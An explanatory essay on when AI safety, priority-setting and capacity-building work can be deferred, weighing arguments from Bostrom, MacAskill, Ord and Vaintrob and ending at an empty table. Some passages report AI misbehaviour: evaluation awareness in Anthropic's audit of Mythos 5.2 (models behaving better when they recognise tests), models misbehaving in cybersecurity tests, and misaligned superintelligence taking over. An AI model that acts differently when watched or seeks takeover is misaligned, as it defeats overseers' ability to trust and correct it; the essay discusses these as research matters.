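# What can wait until AI risk is under control: the timing of AI safety work when researchers are scarce

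## What would be deferred, and until when

AI safety is work to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes research, engineering and policy, as well as recruiting newcomers and studying which dangers to address first. Much of the field focuses on transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of science or by being able to take over if it is misaligned. An AI system is misaligned when it does not reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

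80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, estimates in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that only a few thousand people work on AI safety. They have more tasks than they can finish, and nobody knows how long they have. 80,000 Hours sees at least a decent chance that AI able to compete with humans at almost all intellectual work will arrive within a decade, and thinks that even a 10% chance would justify preparing for it. Some tasks therefore have to wait, possibly forever. Deferral means deliberately leaving a question or task until later, often so that better-informed people or advanced AI can take it up.

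The common suggestion to leave things until AI risk is under control can apply to only part of safety work, because safety work is one of the means of getting the risk under control. If all of it stopped, a government might still halt AI development, or the danger might turn out smaller than people feared, but the waiting would have contributed nothing to either. Anyone making the suggestion therefore needs to say which work would wait and what event would end the wait.

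### Three kinds of work

Direct safety work is research, engineering or policy work that itself lowers the risk from advanced AI. In October 2026, for example, three staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review of a safety argument by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's document and described their review as relatively lightweight. Such a review lowers risk if it catches a mistake before the company relies on the conclusion. It also goes out of date quickly. The document dated from August, and Anthropic had released a newer model by the time the review came out.

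Priority-setting is research into which problems matter most and how to divide people and money among them. The 80,000 Hours article is an example. It compares AI with other world problems and concludes that AI is the most pressing, but concedes that doubt about the speed of change makes it harder to weigh AI against, say, factory farming. Priority-setting also covers larger questions, such as what the long-term future should look like and which problems will matter most after AI. Answering these questions changes what people decide to do next but doesn't by itself make any AI system safer, which is why priority-setting is the work people usually suggest deferring.

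Capacity-building means recruiting, training and organising people so that they can do more work later. A typical example is the paid three-month summer fellowship that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, advertised in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Scholars in economics, law, international relations and related fields would study the effects of advanced AI on society. A fellow may write something useful that summer, but will contribute more by staying in the field for the next ten years.

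These categories overlap, since fellows do research and research trains people. Early technical work can also inform priorities. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord allowed that people might need to do some specialist research early to find out whether a risk is credible. The categories are still worth separating because postponing each kind of work does a different harm. Postponing direct work leaves the risk higher than it need be, while postponing priority-setting may mean that people spend years on the wrong problem. The harm from postponing capacity-building is harder to see, because the loss is all the later work that the missing recruits would have done, including some direct safety work.

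### What "under control" could mean

On the most demanding reading, the risk is under control once researchers have a technical solution to alignment, meaning a method that makes AI systems reliably aligned, including superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). It would be hard to know when that had happened, because a method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant capabilities and tendencies of models might change suddenly with scale. A solution to alignment would also leave some dangers in place, because an AI system that faithfully does what its user intends is no protection against a user who intends to build a weapon or seize power.

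Another sort of control is an enforced halt or limit on development, in which governments, or some other body able to compel AI companies, would stop them from building more capable systems or cap how capable those systems may become. Outsiders could observe a halt more easily than they could verify a technical solution, though secret projects would be a concern. The halt would reduce the risk only while it was enforced. A company's own promise to pause does not count, because the company can withdraw it. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of doing this in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The center's newsletter describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

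The least demanding of the three readings is that competent judges rate the risk as low. It is the only one that is already the subject of regular announcements, because AI companies publish such ratings. But there is no agreed test for it, as two events in November 2026 showed.

On 9 November Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos 5.2 and said that the high-stakes risks from misalignment remained low. TrustList's software directory entry, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, attributes this assessment to the company. On 18 November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while itself warning that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The signatories included the computer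 scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The two verdicts do not strictly contradict each other. Anthropic rated the danger from one model, while the signatories judged a company's conduct and direction. Someone could accept that Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still think the race to build its successors is out of control. Anthropic's rating also covers only one kind of threat. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the August report treats misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons separately, so a low rating for misalignment does not settle the other two.

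Even on its narrow subject, the rating depends heavily on judgement. In the August report, Anthropic argues from a chain of claims whose probabilities are given in words. For example, it considers severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice "very unlikely", and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and a 75% chance that the safeguards hold. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 2% × 25%, or 0.5%. A second reader who takes them to mean 8% and 55% gets 8% × 45%, or 3.6%, about seven times as much, yet both could call the result low. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic's rating of the November model but described such assessments as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers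 a great deal of data and then makes a judgement call.

Some of the data are hard to interpret, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better then than it does elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until somebody measures that, good conduct in an audit is weaker evidence of good conduct in ordinary use.

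Outside graders use other standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives letter grades to AI companies. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, and no company earned an A in any category. Tegmark, who chairs the institute, also signed the statement against Anthropic, which is consistent with the ranking if one thinks that even the top company is not safe. Mistral, a French company that came last, objected to the index's criteria, telling reporters for Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises companies whose models customers can download and fit with their own safety controls.

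When deferred work can begin depends on who judges whether the risk is under control. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first attempt at such an assessment, described the misalignment risk from its models as "very low, but not fully negligible". A researcher who took that as the signal could have turned to the postponed questions more than a year ago, while one who wanted the signatories of the November statement to agree first would still be waiting. A company can also revise its assessment upward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the risk rating from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

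### Timelines, diminishing returns and lead time

AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. They work best as probabilities spread over years. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of arrival at 10% by the end of 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2050. A sensible plan has to be of some use in 2028 and still of some use in 2050, but someone who reduces the forecast to "2035" loses the information that shows this.

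Work on a problem has diminishing returns when each extra unit of work achieves less than the one before. If a manuscript has 100 misprints and each proofreader catches 60% of those left, the first finds 60, the second 24 and the third about 10. The third might do more good on a manuscript that nobody has checked. The same holds for researchers, so even people who rank one problem far above all others may not want every researcher on it. Returns also diminish when work is crowded into a short period. Ord points out that a hundred people who start late and work side by side may get less done than a smaller number who start early and build on one another's results.

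Lead time is the time from starting to train a person or build an institution to getting useful work from them. Ord gives the examples of a degree, which is more useful early in a career because there are more years left to use it, and a skyscraper, where builders must finish one storey before starting the next, however many builders there are. Institutions can take even longer. 80,000 Hours notes that about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris climate agreement.

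Lead time has to be considered together with AI timelines. If a newcomer needs four years of training, the chance that they finish too late to help before transformative AI arrives is the chance that it arrives within those four years. Whether that chance is 30% or 5%, the training takes the same resources.

### The two positions

People who would postpone other large questions about the future argue that losing control of advanced AI could end humanity's chance to settle them, so the few researchers able to reduce that risk should do so first. Most of the other questions will still be there afterwards, and those who take them up then will know far more about the world they are planning for and may have very capable AI to help them think. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, suggests postponing what he calls "eternal questions".

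Their opponents reply that some of these questions can't wait, because governments and companies will make choices before transformative AI arrives, or soon after, and some of those choices may be hard to undo. Researchers also take years to train, so a field has to recruit them well before it needs their work. Many opponents also doubt that priority-setting takes much away from safety, since a moral philosopher or an economist who joins to work on long-term questions might never have done technical AI research otherwise.

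The disagreement depends largely on when transformative AI is expected and how many people are willing to do the work. An early date makes existing researchers' time more valuable and leaves newcomers less time to become useful, but it also means the chance to act on some questions will end sooner. If a field has 100 researchers and moves ten of them from direct safety work to priority-setting, it loses a tenth of its direct work, or somewhat less once diminishing returns have set in. If ten new people come from outside instead, the direct work loses only the hours experienced researchers spend training and managing them.

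## The argument that questions of priority can wait

### What an early answer is worth

At the start of the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machine intelligence, Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is the benefit of having the information earlier than it would otherwise have come. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2030 that somebody else would have proved in 2035, the world has the theorem five years earlier, however difficult the proof. Whether that was a good use of the mathematician's time depends on what else they could have done with it. Bostrom repeats a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it.

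Getting a result five years sooner can matter a great deal if people use it at once. When its only use is as a foundation for more theory, Bostrom thinks getting it sooner has great value only if that theory is important and urgent.

Superintelligence could reduce this gain. If an AI system able to prove the theorem arrives in 2032, the mathematician has brought the proof forward by two years instead of five. Bostrom expects superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human intelligence, to do better than today's thinkers on fundamental questions of science and philosophy. He would therefore leave some of the "eternal questions" to "our hopefully more competent successors", while people now concentrate on making such successors more likely to exist. He accepts that metaphysics may be worth knowing for its own sake, but thinks this indirect route may lead to answers sooner.

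Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, adds in *Superintelligence 29*, her guide to the chapter, that solving a problem early also frees whoever would have solved it later to do something else. This matters much less if the later solver would have been one of a million copies of an AI system than if it would have been a human philosopher with other good ideas.

Bostrom thinks some work on priorities should not wait. He wants people to work on problems whose solutions they will need before the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise of machine intelligence to far beyond the human level. He also prefers problems where a solution would be good on many moral views and where a little extra effort makes a noticeable difference. He thinks a little extra effort toward world peace would achieve little, because so many people have already tried. In his view, capacity-building and strategic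 analysis meet these criteria best. Strategic analysis is the search for ideas that could overturn a person's view of what is worth doing, and he says it has to cover moral questions as well as factual ones.

Much of that is setting priorities, which Bostrom wants done early. He thinks it could be worth giving up some technical progress in the short term to recruit people who genuinely care about safety. His chapter supports postponing metaphysics, but it gives little support for postponing the question of which dangers matter most.

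### The long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed postponing a different question, that of what humanity should ultimately do with its future. In 2018 interviews excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he said of where societies ought to be going that "the key thing is to punt it". He wanted humanity first to reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, and then to spend a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems.

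His reason is that people are probably making moral mistakes they can't yet see. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. MacAskill suggests that ten billion people might spend 10,000 years on the problem, and elsewhere mentions a million years. These periods are short compared with how long civilisation might last. If it lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to seven hours of an 80-year life, and most people would think for at least that long before choosing a career.

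*Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises how Toby Ord fits the idea into a sequence of three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low. An existential catastrophe is extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The long reflection is the second stage, and in the third humanity tries to achieve whatever it has decided is best. Starting to reflect now would do no harm on this plan, but reaching safety is more urgent.

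MacAskill said that ordering a very capable AI to find out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", because it would close off too many options. He preferred to have AI systems supply arguments while people kept the final judgement or handed it over gradually.

The forum entry also reports an objection from Stocker (2020) and Hanson (2021) that getting the risk close to zero would almost certainly take large and irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and cognitive enhancement, which people were supposed to leave for the reflection. For example, a world government strong enough to rule out engineered pandemics would already have settled much about how people live.

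Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects to the assumption about who will do the reflecting. Leaving moral philosophy to later generations works well if careful, well-meaning people are then in charge and willing to change course, but in that case most of the bad futures have already been avoided. Gloor is more worried about futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. He was writing for readers whose main moral concern is to prevent suffering, and he grants that keeping options open has some value for them too. His point also holds for other moral views, because preventing extinction doesn't guarantee that the survivors will want to reflect.

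### The argument as a dilemma

A more recent version of the argument drops the thousands of years of human thought and relies on AI for the answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set it out before replying to it. In outline it runs:

1. Many of the other challenges will arise only after someone has built superintelligence.
2. If that superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and the other challenges will no longer matter.
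3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other challenges.
4. Either way, alignment is the only challenge that people need to prepare for now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this reasoning is right in many cases, and give drug discovery as an example. If AI will soon make the search for new drugs much faster, a chemist who looks for candidates by hand makes a difference only to the period before that AI arrives. Suppose the chemist finds one promising candidate a year for three years, and the AI then finds a thousand in its first year. The three early candidates may benefit some patients by reaching them sooner, but within a few years the chemist's search will hardly matter to medicine.

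They treat nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences in much the same way. Both will probably arrive late in a period of rapid technological change, so they see limited value in preparing now. They would still like at least a few people to build expertise, because these technologies could affect how other challenges turn out.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some challenges will arise, and some chances to deal with them will pass, before aligned superintelligence can help. The dilemma is weaker in those cases. The third step also depends on the people who control an aligned system, because it will solve the other problems only if they want them solved.

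### What scarcity adds

Even where the dilemma succeeds, it shows only that early work on the other questions achieves little. Many harmless activities achieve little, so the argument that people should leave these questions alone also has to show that working on them does some harm. The shortage of researchers is meant to supply that harm. If each person who takes up a deferrable question is one fewer person working on safety, the safety work they would have done is lost.

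Suppose that a year of safety research does 10 units of good, while a year spent on a question that AI will answer later anyway does 1 unit, by providing the answer a little sooner. Someone who could do either job does 9 units less good by choosing the question. A specialist in ethics who would do only half a unit of good as a safety researcher does half a unit more by choosing the question. A specialist who would never consider safety research does 1 unit more, if their usual work does no good by this measure. The question is equally deferrable in all three cases, and the results differ only because the researchers have different alternatives.

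When researchers are scarce, it can also be right to pass over a question that can't wait. If work on an urgent question is worth 6 units a year and safety research is worth 10, a person who could do either should still choose safety research, even though the chance to answer the question will be lost. People sometimes say that a question can wait when they mean that they have something better to do. The difference matters once more researchers become available, because the urgent question is then worth working on, while work on a question that can wait is still worth only 1 unit.

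Bostrom's advice to mathematicians and philosophers therefore assumes that they can do the more pressing work reasonably well and that this work keeps its value as more people join. When Grace asked her reading group whether humanity should put off non-urgent scientific questions, one reader agreed in general but expected that safety research might soon run into diminishing returns, since human-level AI then seemed some way off. Another disagreed completely, arguing that the hardest problems in Bostrom's book are about what people mean by "value" and that philosophy is the field that has fallen behind. If that is right, at least some of the philosophy is part of making AI safe, and it was a mistake to list it among the things to postpone.

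### From single questions to whole causes

People who work on farm animal welfare, nuclear risk or global health hear a broader version of the argument, which is that AI will soon make their projects pointless too. This version has a hopeful, a grim and a cautious form.

The optimistic version of the argument is that aligned AI will solve the other problems. This is most plausible for problems that mainly require more knowledge, and less plausible for factory farming. AI might design a cheap way of growing meat without animals, and investors might build the plants within a couple of years. But customers would still have to want the product, legislators would have to allow it, and the existing meat companies would be using AI too. An AI system that follows its users' wishes might instead make factory farms more efficient. Anyone confident that AI will solve everything else would also need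 to explain why it won't solve alignment, because if it will, safety research could wait too.

On the grim view, misaligned AI will destroy whatever other projects have achieved. A full-scale nuclear war might do so too, yet hardly anyone concludes that all work except preventing nuclear war should stop. How much the threat reduces a project's expected value depends on the probability of catastrophe. A project whose benefits would come afterwards keeps 90% of its expected value if that probability is 10%, but only 10% if it is 90%. A project also keeps any benefits it produces before the catastrophe, such as the suffering that a welfare reform spares hens next year.

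The cautious version of the argument is that people should save money, keep their options open and make new plans after the upheaval from AI is over. AI may change laws, prices and institutions so much that today's plans stop making sense. But some knowledge will probably last, including what is known about whether chickens can suffer. Pausing also risks losing experts, who find other jobs and may not be available when work resumes. Plans for AI policy are as vulnerable to upheaval as other plans, so anyone who followed this advice would have to pause much AI work too.

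These objections refute the claim that other work is useless, but they do not show that a particular person should choose that work. Many people favour AI work simply because they think it matters more, and they can accept every objection above. They can also claim, more moderately, that AI greatly reduces the value of other work without eliminating it. Suppose AI removes 70% of the value of a project that was worth 10 units. The remaining 3 units are worth having, but someone who could do 4 units of good in AI safety should do that instead.

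The discount will vary between projects, though, and some projects will become more valuable. Controls on the ingredients for biological weapons do only modest good while an attacker's main obstacle is knowing how to make one. If AI supplies that knowledge, the ingredients become the main obstacle and the controls are worth more. Before transformative AI arrives, somebody has to work out which projects gain value and which lose it, because the answer will be of little use afterwards. This is ordinary priority-setting, and people who want to concentrate on AI need the answer as much as anyone else.

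### Are futures either excellent or worthless?

The dilemma is more persuasive to someone who thinks that the future will be either superb or worthless, depending on whether humanity avoids catastrophe. In that case, there is little left to gain from answering the other questions well. Bostrom has proposed a rule that fits this view, called Maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome". Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should make existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible.

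MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue against Maxipok. They write P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. With b for doing nothing useful and x for some action, the gain from the action is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

An action can matter both by making catastrophe less likely and by changing how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided.

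Their main example is a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a future without the government is worth 100, the first part of the formula is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1. The second is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. The government would therefore lower the expected value of the future by 4, yet following Maxipok would mean creating it.

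Maxipok would be safe to follow if no action could change K by much. MacAskill and Assadi use "Dichotomy" for the claim that possible futures fall into two clusters, one with value near zero and one with some very high value, and that nothing people do can produce a future in between. They consider three reasons for believing it.

One is that any reasonably good civilisation will drift towards the best one. They object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid ever hearing the arguments. Another is that value has an upper limit which is fairly easy to approach, so a hundred billion happy people on a healthy Earth might already be close to it. But misery doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. Futures could then vary enormously in how bad they are, and survival might even be bad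 in expectation, in which case the argument wouldn't support maximising the chance of survival.

The remaining reason is that the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses. The evidence for this is thin and mixed. In one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Yet the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic and argue that even such a large gap wouldn't establish Dichotomy, because different groups may divide the future's resources between them. If people who use resources in the best way control a tenth of them, the future has roughly a tenth of its possible value, which is well above zero and far below the maximum.

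Several readers of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, were not convinced. One pointed out that with a very large number of groups the differences would average out, leaving most futures about equally good. Another noted that Bostrom had called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best. An example where a rule of thumb fails doesn't refute it, and critics would have to show that some other rule does better in practice. A third thought that Maxipok was easier to agree on, since the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world while disagreeing about nearly everything else. These are good defences of Maxipok as a practical guide, but they give less support to the claim that only alignment needs attention now. A stable worldwide tyranny also counts as an existential catastrophe, so someone who follows Maxipok has reason to try to prevent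 one even if every AI system is aligned.

If Dichotomy is false, more is at stake in the other questions, and work on them can compete with safety research. Suppose that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% and that the surviving future would average 60% of the best possible value. A safety team that raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point adds 0.005 × 60, or 0.3 points, of expected value. A team that raises the value of the surviving future by half a point through work on political institutions adds 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If the chance of survival is 60%, the two teams add the same amount, and if it is 20%, the institutions team adds only 0.1. Pessimists about AI therefore have a reason to put safety first that doesn't depend on Dichotomy.

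The institutions team adds its 0.4 points only if nobody would have done the same work later. If aligned AI would have brought about the same improvement anyway, the team contributes almost nothing, whether or not Dichotomy is true. Bostrom's point about the value of early answers therefore holds even if the argument against Maxipok succeeds. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people should attend to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, but a question can pass that test even if later people could answer it just as well.

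The danger in waiting is lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. MacAskill and Assadi judge that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. A sceptic who replies that nothing short of extinction has lasting effects, because even the effects of dictatorships and world wars fade over millions of years, would also undermine the case for having everybody work on alignment. AI that wiped out humanity would leave behind a civilisation of human origin, run by machines. If only the end of all such civilisation matters in the long run, preventing an AI takeover would not be a priority either.

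## Questions that cannot be left to later AI

In reply to the dilemma argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that some problems will need attention before aligned superintelligence exists, or will be best influenced before then. They also think that what people do now could affect how much help they eventually get from AI.

### How chances close

A group could seize control of a country with AI that falls short of superintelligence, provided the AI can replace the people whose cooperation the group would otherwise need. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse an order. A leader who controls drones and an automated bureaucracy depends on far fewer people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI taking over on its own, because AI systems can take over more easily when they are helping people who already have some power.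 If the group succeeds and superintelligence arrives two years later, nobody else can use it to restore the balance of power, because the group will control it.

Early work can sometimes delay a problem until help is available. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time. This would give later people and AI systems the chance to decide how to divide the galaxy.

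Other problems will arise late, but governments are already setting precedents for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Today's norms for these weapons could affect how readily countries build drone armies later. Their other example is space law. They wrote in 2025 that major new agreements were likely by around 2027, and that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. If a 2027 agreement lasted half as long, it would still be in force in the 2050s.

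The attempt to set rules for autonomous weapons has since stalled. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that the countries had made no firm commitment. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States was also opposed. Armies that deploy such weapons in the meantime will help settle what counts as normal. So there is a real chance to set a precedent, but better research on what the rules should be would probably not have changed Russia's position.

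Some work also takes years no matter how good the advice is. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced the trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A superintelligent adviser might have analysed the data in an afternoon, but it would not have shortened the notice period.

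People learn and change jobs slowly too. If humans stay in charge, presidents and chief executives will make enormous decisions using what they already know. Their terms usually last years, so those in power when superintelligence arrives will often have taken office well before. They also cannot always think faster when events speed up. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

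Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with power. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, China has a 20% chance, and the winner could take everything. The two countries could agree in advance that the United States will get 80% of power and resources and China 20%, whoever wins. China's average share is 20% with or without the deal, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20% is worth more than a 20% chance of the whole. The first fifth of the world's resources provides security and prosperity, and the last fifth adds much less.

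Suppose the value of a share is its square root. China then values the guaranteed fifth at √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble at 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. The United States values its guaranteed share at √0.8, or about 0.89, and the gamble at 0.8, so both gain from the deal. But once the United States has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth only 0.89, so it has no reason to share.

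The incentive to make the deal starts to weaken before anyone wins. If the United States comes to believe it has a 99% chance of winning, a 99-to-1 split raises its expected value only from 0.99 to 0.995, which may not be worth the trouble of negotiating. A government that values every extra share equally gains nothing from the deal at any stage. The winner will also be strong enough to break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making the promise credible would be very hard.

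The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason and more means to resist restrictions.

Finally, early work can affect what help people get from AI, and when. Collecting good data and defining a problem clearly could let AI work on it sooner. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, getting a useful tool three months earlier equals gaining two and a half years at the old pace. Governments may also need to change their rules before they can use such tools. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

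Developers have to decide whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician or question the politician's assumptions, and whether it should obey a president whose order seems to violate the constitution. Those decisions may carry over to later systems. Developers and governments will also influence who gets access to AI advisers. If only a few leaders have superintelligent advice, other people will find it hard to hold them to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access, as long as it does not increase other catastrophic risks.

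The last reason for starting early, to prepare data or questions for later AI, is the easiest to abuse because almost any researcher could claim it. It justifies early work only when someone can name the help from AI that would come later or be worse without that work.

### Sorting questions by when people need the answers

In a field such as space governance, some questions cannot wait and others can. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a February 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by Lizka Vaintrob of the research organisation Forethought, offers a way to tell them apart. It covers AI strategy, which is research on how the transition to advanced AI may go and what people should do about it.

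Vaintrob wants strategy researchers to concentrate on the early period of that transition, defined as ending a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times its present level. Vaintrob's rough guess is that this will take five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15, so the period would end around 2031 but possibly as early as 2027 or as late as 2041. Once capacity is that high, a year of human research done today will matter much less, unless it has already informed a decision or made the AI help arrive sooner.

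Urgent questions include how AI and the AI industry will develop over the next few years, which dangers will appear before superintelligence, and which early actions will be hard to reverse. Vaintrob also gives high priority to work on some basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is. AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones, so human work on concepts could stay useful for longer.

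Vaintrob would work on broad questions about later stages now and postpone the specific ones. For example, it may be useful now to ask which laws would help people manage fairly weak AI systems, but a legal code for living alongside superintelligent agents can wait. By default, a later-stage question should wait unless somebody has a positive reason to take it up. Vaintrob recommends a quick first attempt even at the questions judged able to wait, in case that judgement is wrong.

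Alignment of superintelligence is on the list of later-stage issues. Vaintrob would postpone much of the work on scenarios in which superintelligence arrives in a world otherwise like today's, but would continue research on making early systems trustworthy. By this standard, some research outside safety is too urgent to postpone, even though some safety research can wait.

Ord replied that the argument is sound but weaker than it looks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do over 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will add almost nothing. Work on the question today then keeps about half its expected value. If the chance of AI help is 90%, the work keeps about a tenth. Ord thinks the best project in one category is fairly often more than twice as good as the best in another, so a researcher may be right to choose the later-stage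 question even after halving its value. Timing would then be one factor in the choice and would not rule out a question by itself.

He applied the same reasoning to a whole field, assuming that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same amount of value. The best amount of work on a topic is then proportional to the chance that AI will not make it redundant. Suppose that 33 researchers have two equally important topics, and AI certainly won't make the first redundant. If there is a 50% chance that AI will make the second redundant, 22 researchers should work on the first and 11 on the second. If the chance is 90%, the split should be 30 and 3. In both cases, the second topic gets more than the minimal effort that Vaintrob recommends.

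Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but questioned whether halving is the right adjustment. If AI help makes early work redundant, the work matters only in worlds where the help fails to arrive, so researchers should estimate how much they could achieve in those worlds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the help fails to arrive, and a study would be worth 10 units in normal circumstances. Halving values the study at 5 units. But it might be worth only 4 in a world that has gone badly enough for the help to fail, which reduces its expected value to 2. If it would be worth 16 there, because nobody else had done the analysis, its expected value is 8. Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether his method usually gives a higher or lower value than halving, and Ord agreed that the method was technically correct.

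Cotton-Barratt and Ord still disagreed about how confident anyone can be that the help will come. Cotton-Barratt thought that the chance could exceed 90% for some questions. His example was that someone before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. Ord thought that few questions would reach 90%, because outside researchers might not have access to the best tools, AI might improve at engineering long before philosophy, and people might need an answer early because ideas take time to spread. The Moon example covers more than a century, while Vaintrob's best guess for the early period is five years, so the example gives little assurance about a decision due in 2029. Ord's caution seems right for decisions that soon.

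### Deciding where researchers go

How to divide scarce researchers is a special case, because people answer the question even when they try to postpone it. Suppose an organisation has 16 researchers working on misalignment and four on other risks, and its director decides to wait until AI can advise on the right balance. After four years, the organisation will have spent 64 researcher-years on misalignment and 16 on the other risks. The director will have chosen that division without considering whether it was a good one. Ord calls work on such choices "course setting".

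A donor has more freedom over timing than a director, who cannot save a researcher's time in 2027 for use in 2031. *Cause prio cruxes in 2026*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks readers to imagine receiving $20 million at the start of 2026 that they must give away, on any timetable they like. Such a donor can keep the money in a bank until the important questions have better answers.

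Research on the division also loses value as the work it could have guided gets done. Suppose a study takes two researcher-years and has a 20% chance of finding a division that makes 100 researchers 5% more productive. If they have four years of work ahead of them, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 × 4, or four researcher-years, which is twice what the study takes. If they have only one year left, the expected gain is one researcher-year, which is too little to justify the study.

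The calculation also depends on whether the answer would change what anyone does. The forum user jackva objected to a public debate about extinction versus other risks because few projects differ predictably along those lines. If every plausible answer would leave the 100 researchers in the same jobs, studying the question early gains nothing. A director therefore needs only an answer good enough to choose between this year's options, rather than a complete theory of what matters most, and can revise that answer next year.

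### Four questions to ask

The different reasons for starting early suggest a test. To find out whether a question can wait, ask:

1. Will somebody have to act on the answer before they have AI that can supply it and that they are able to use?
2. Does anything that a later answer would depend on have to start now, such as a negotiation, a precedent or a person's training?
3. If nobody works on the question, will events settle it in a way that is hard to undo?
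4. Would work done now change what anybody does, or improve the help that AI can give later?

A question cannot wait if at least one of the first two answers is yes and both of the last two are yes. Otherwise, either it can wait or early work on it would be useless. The table applies this test to five cases.

| Case | Decision comes first? | Early start needed? | Hard to undo? | Would work now help? | Result |
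|---|---|---|---|---|---|
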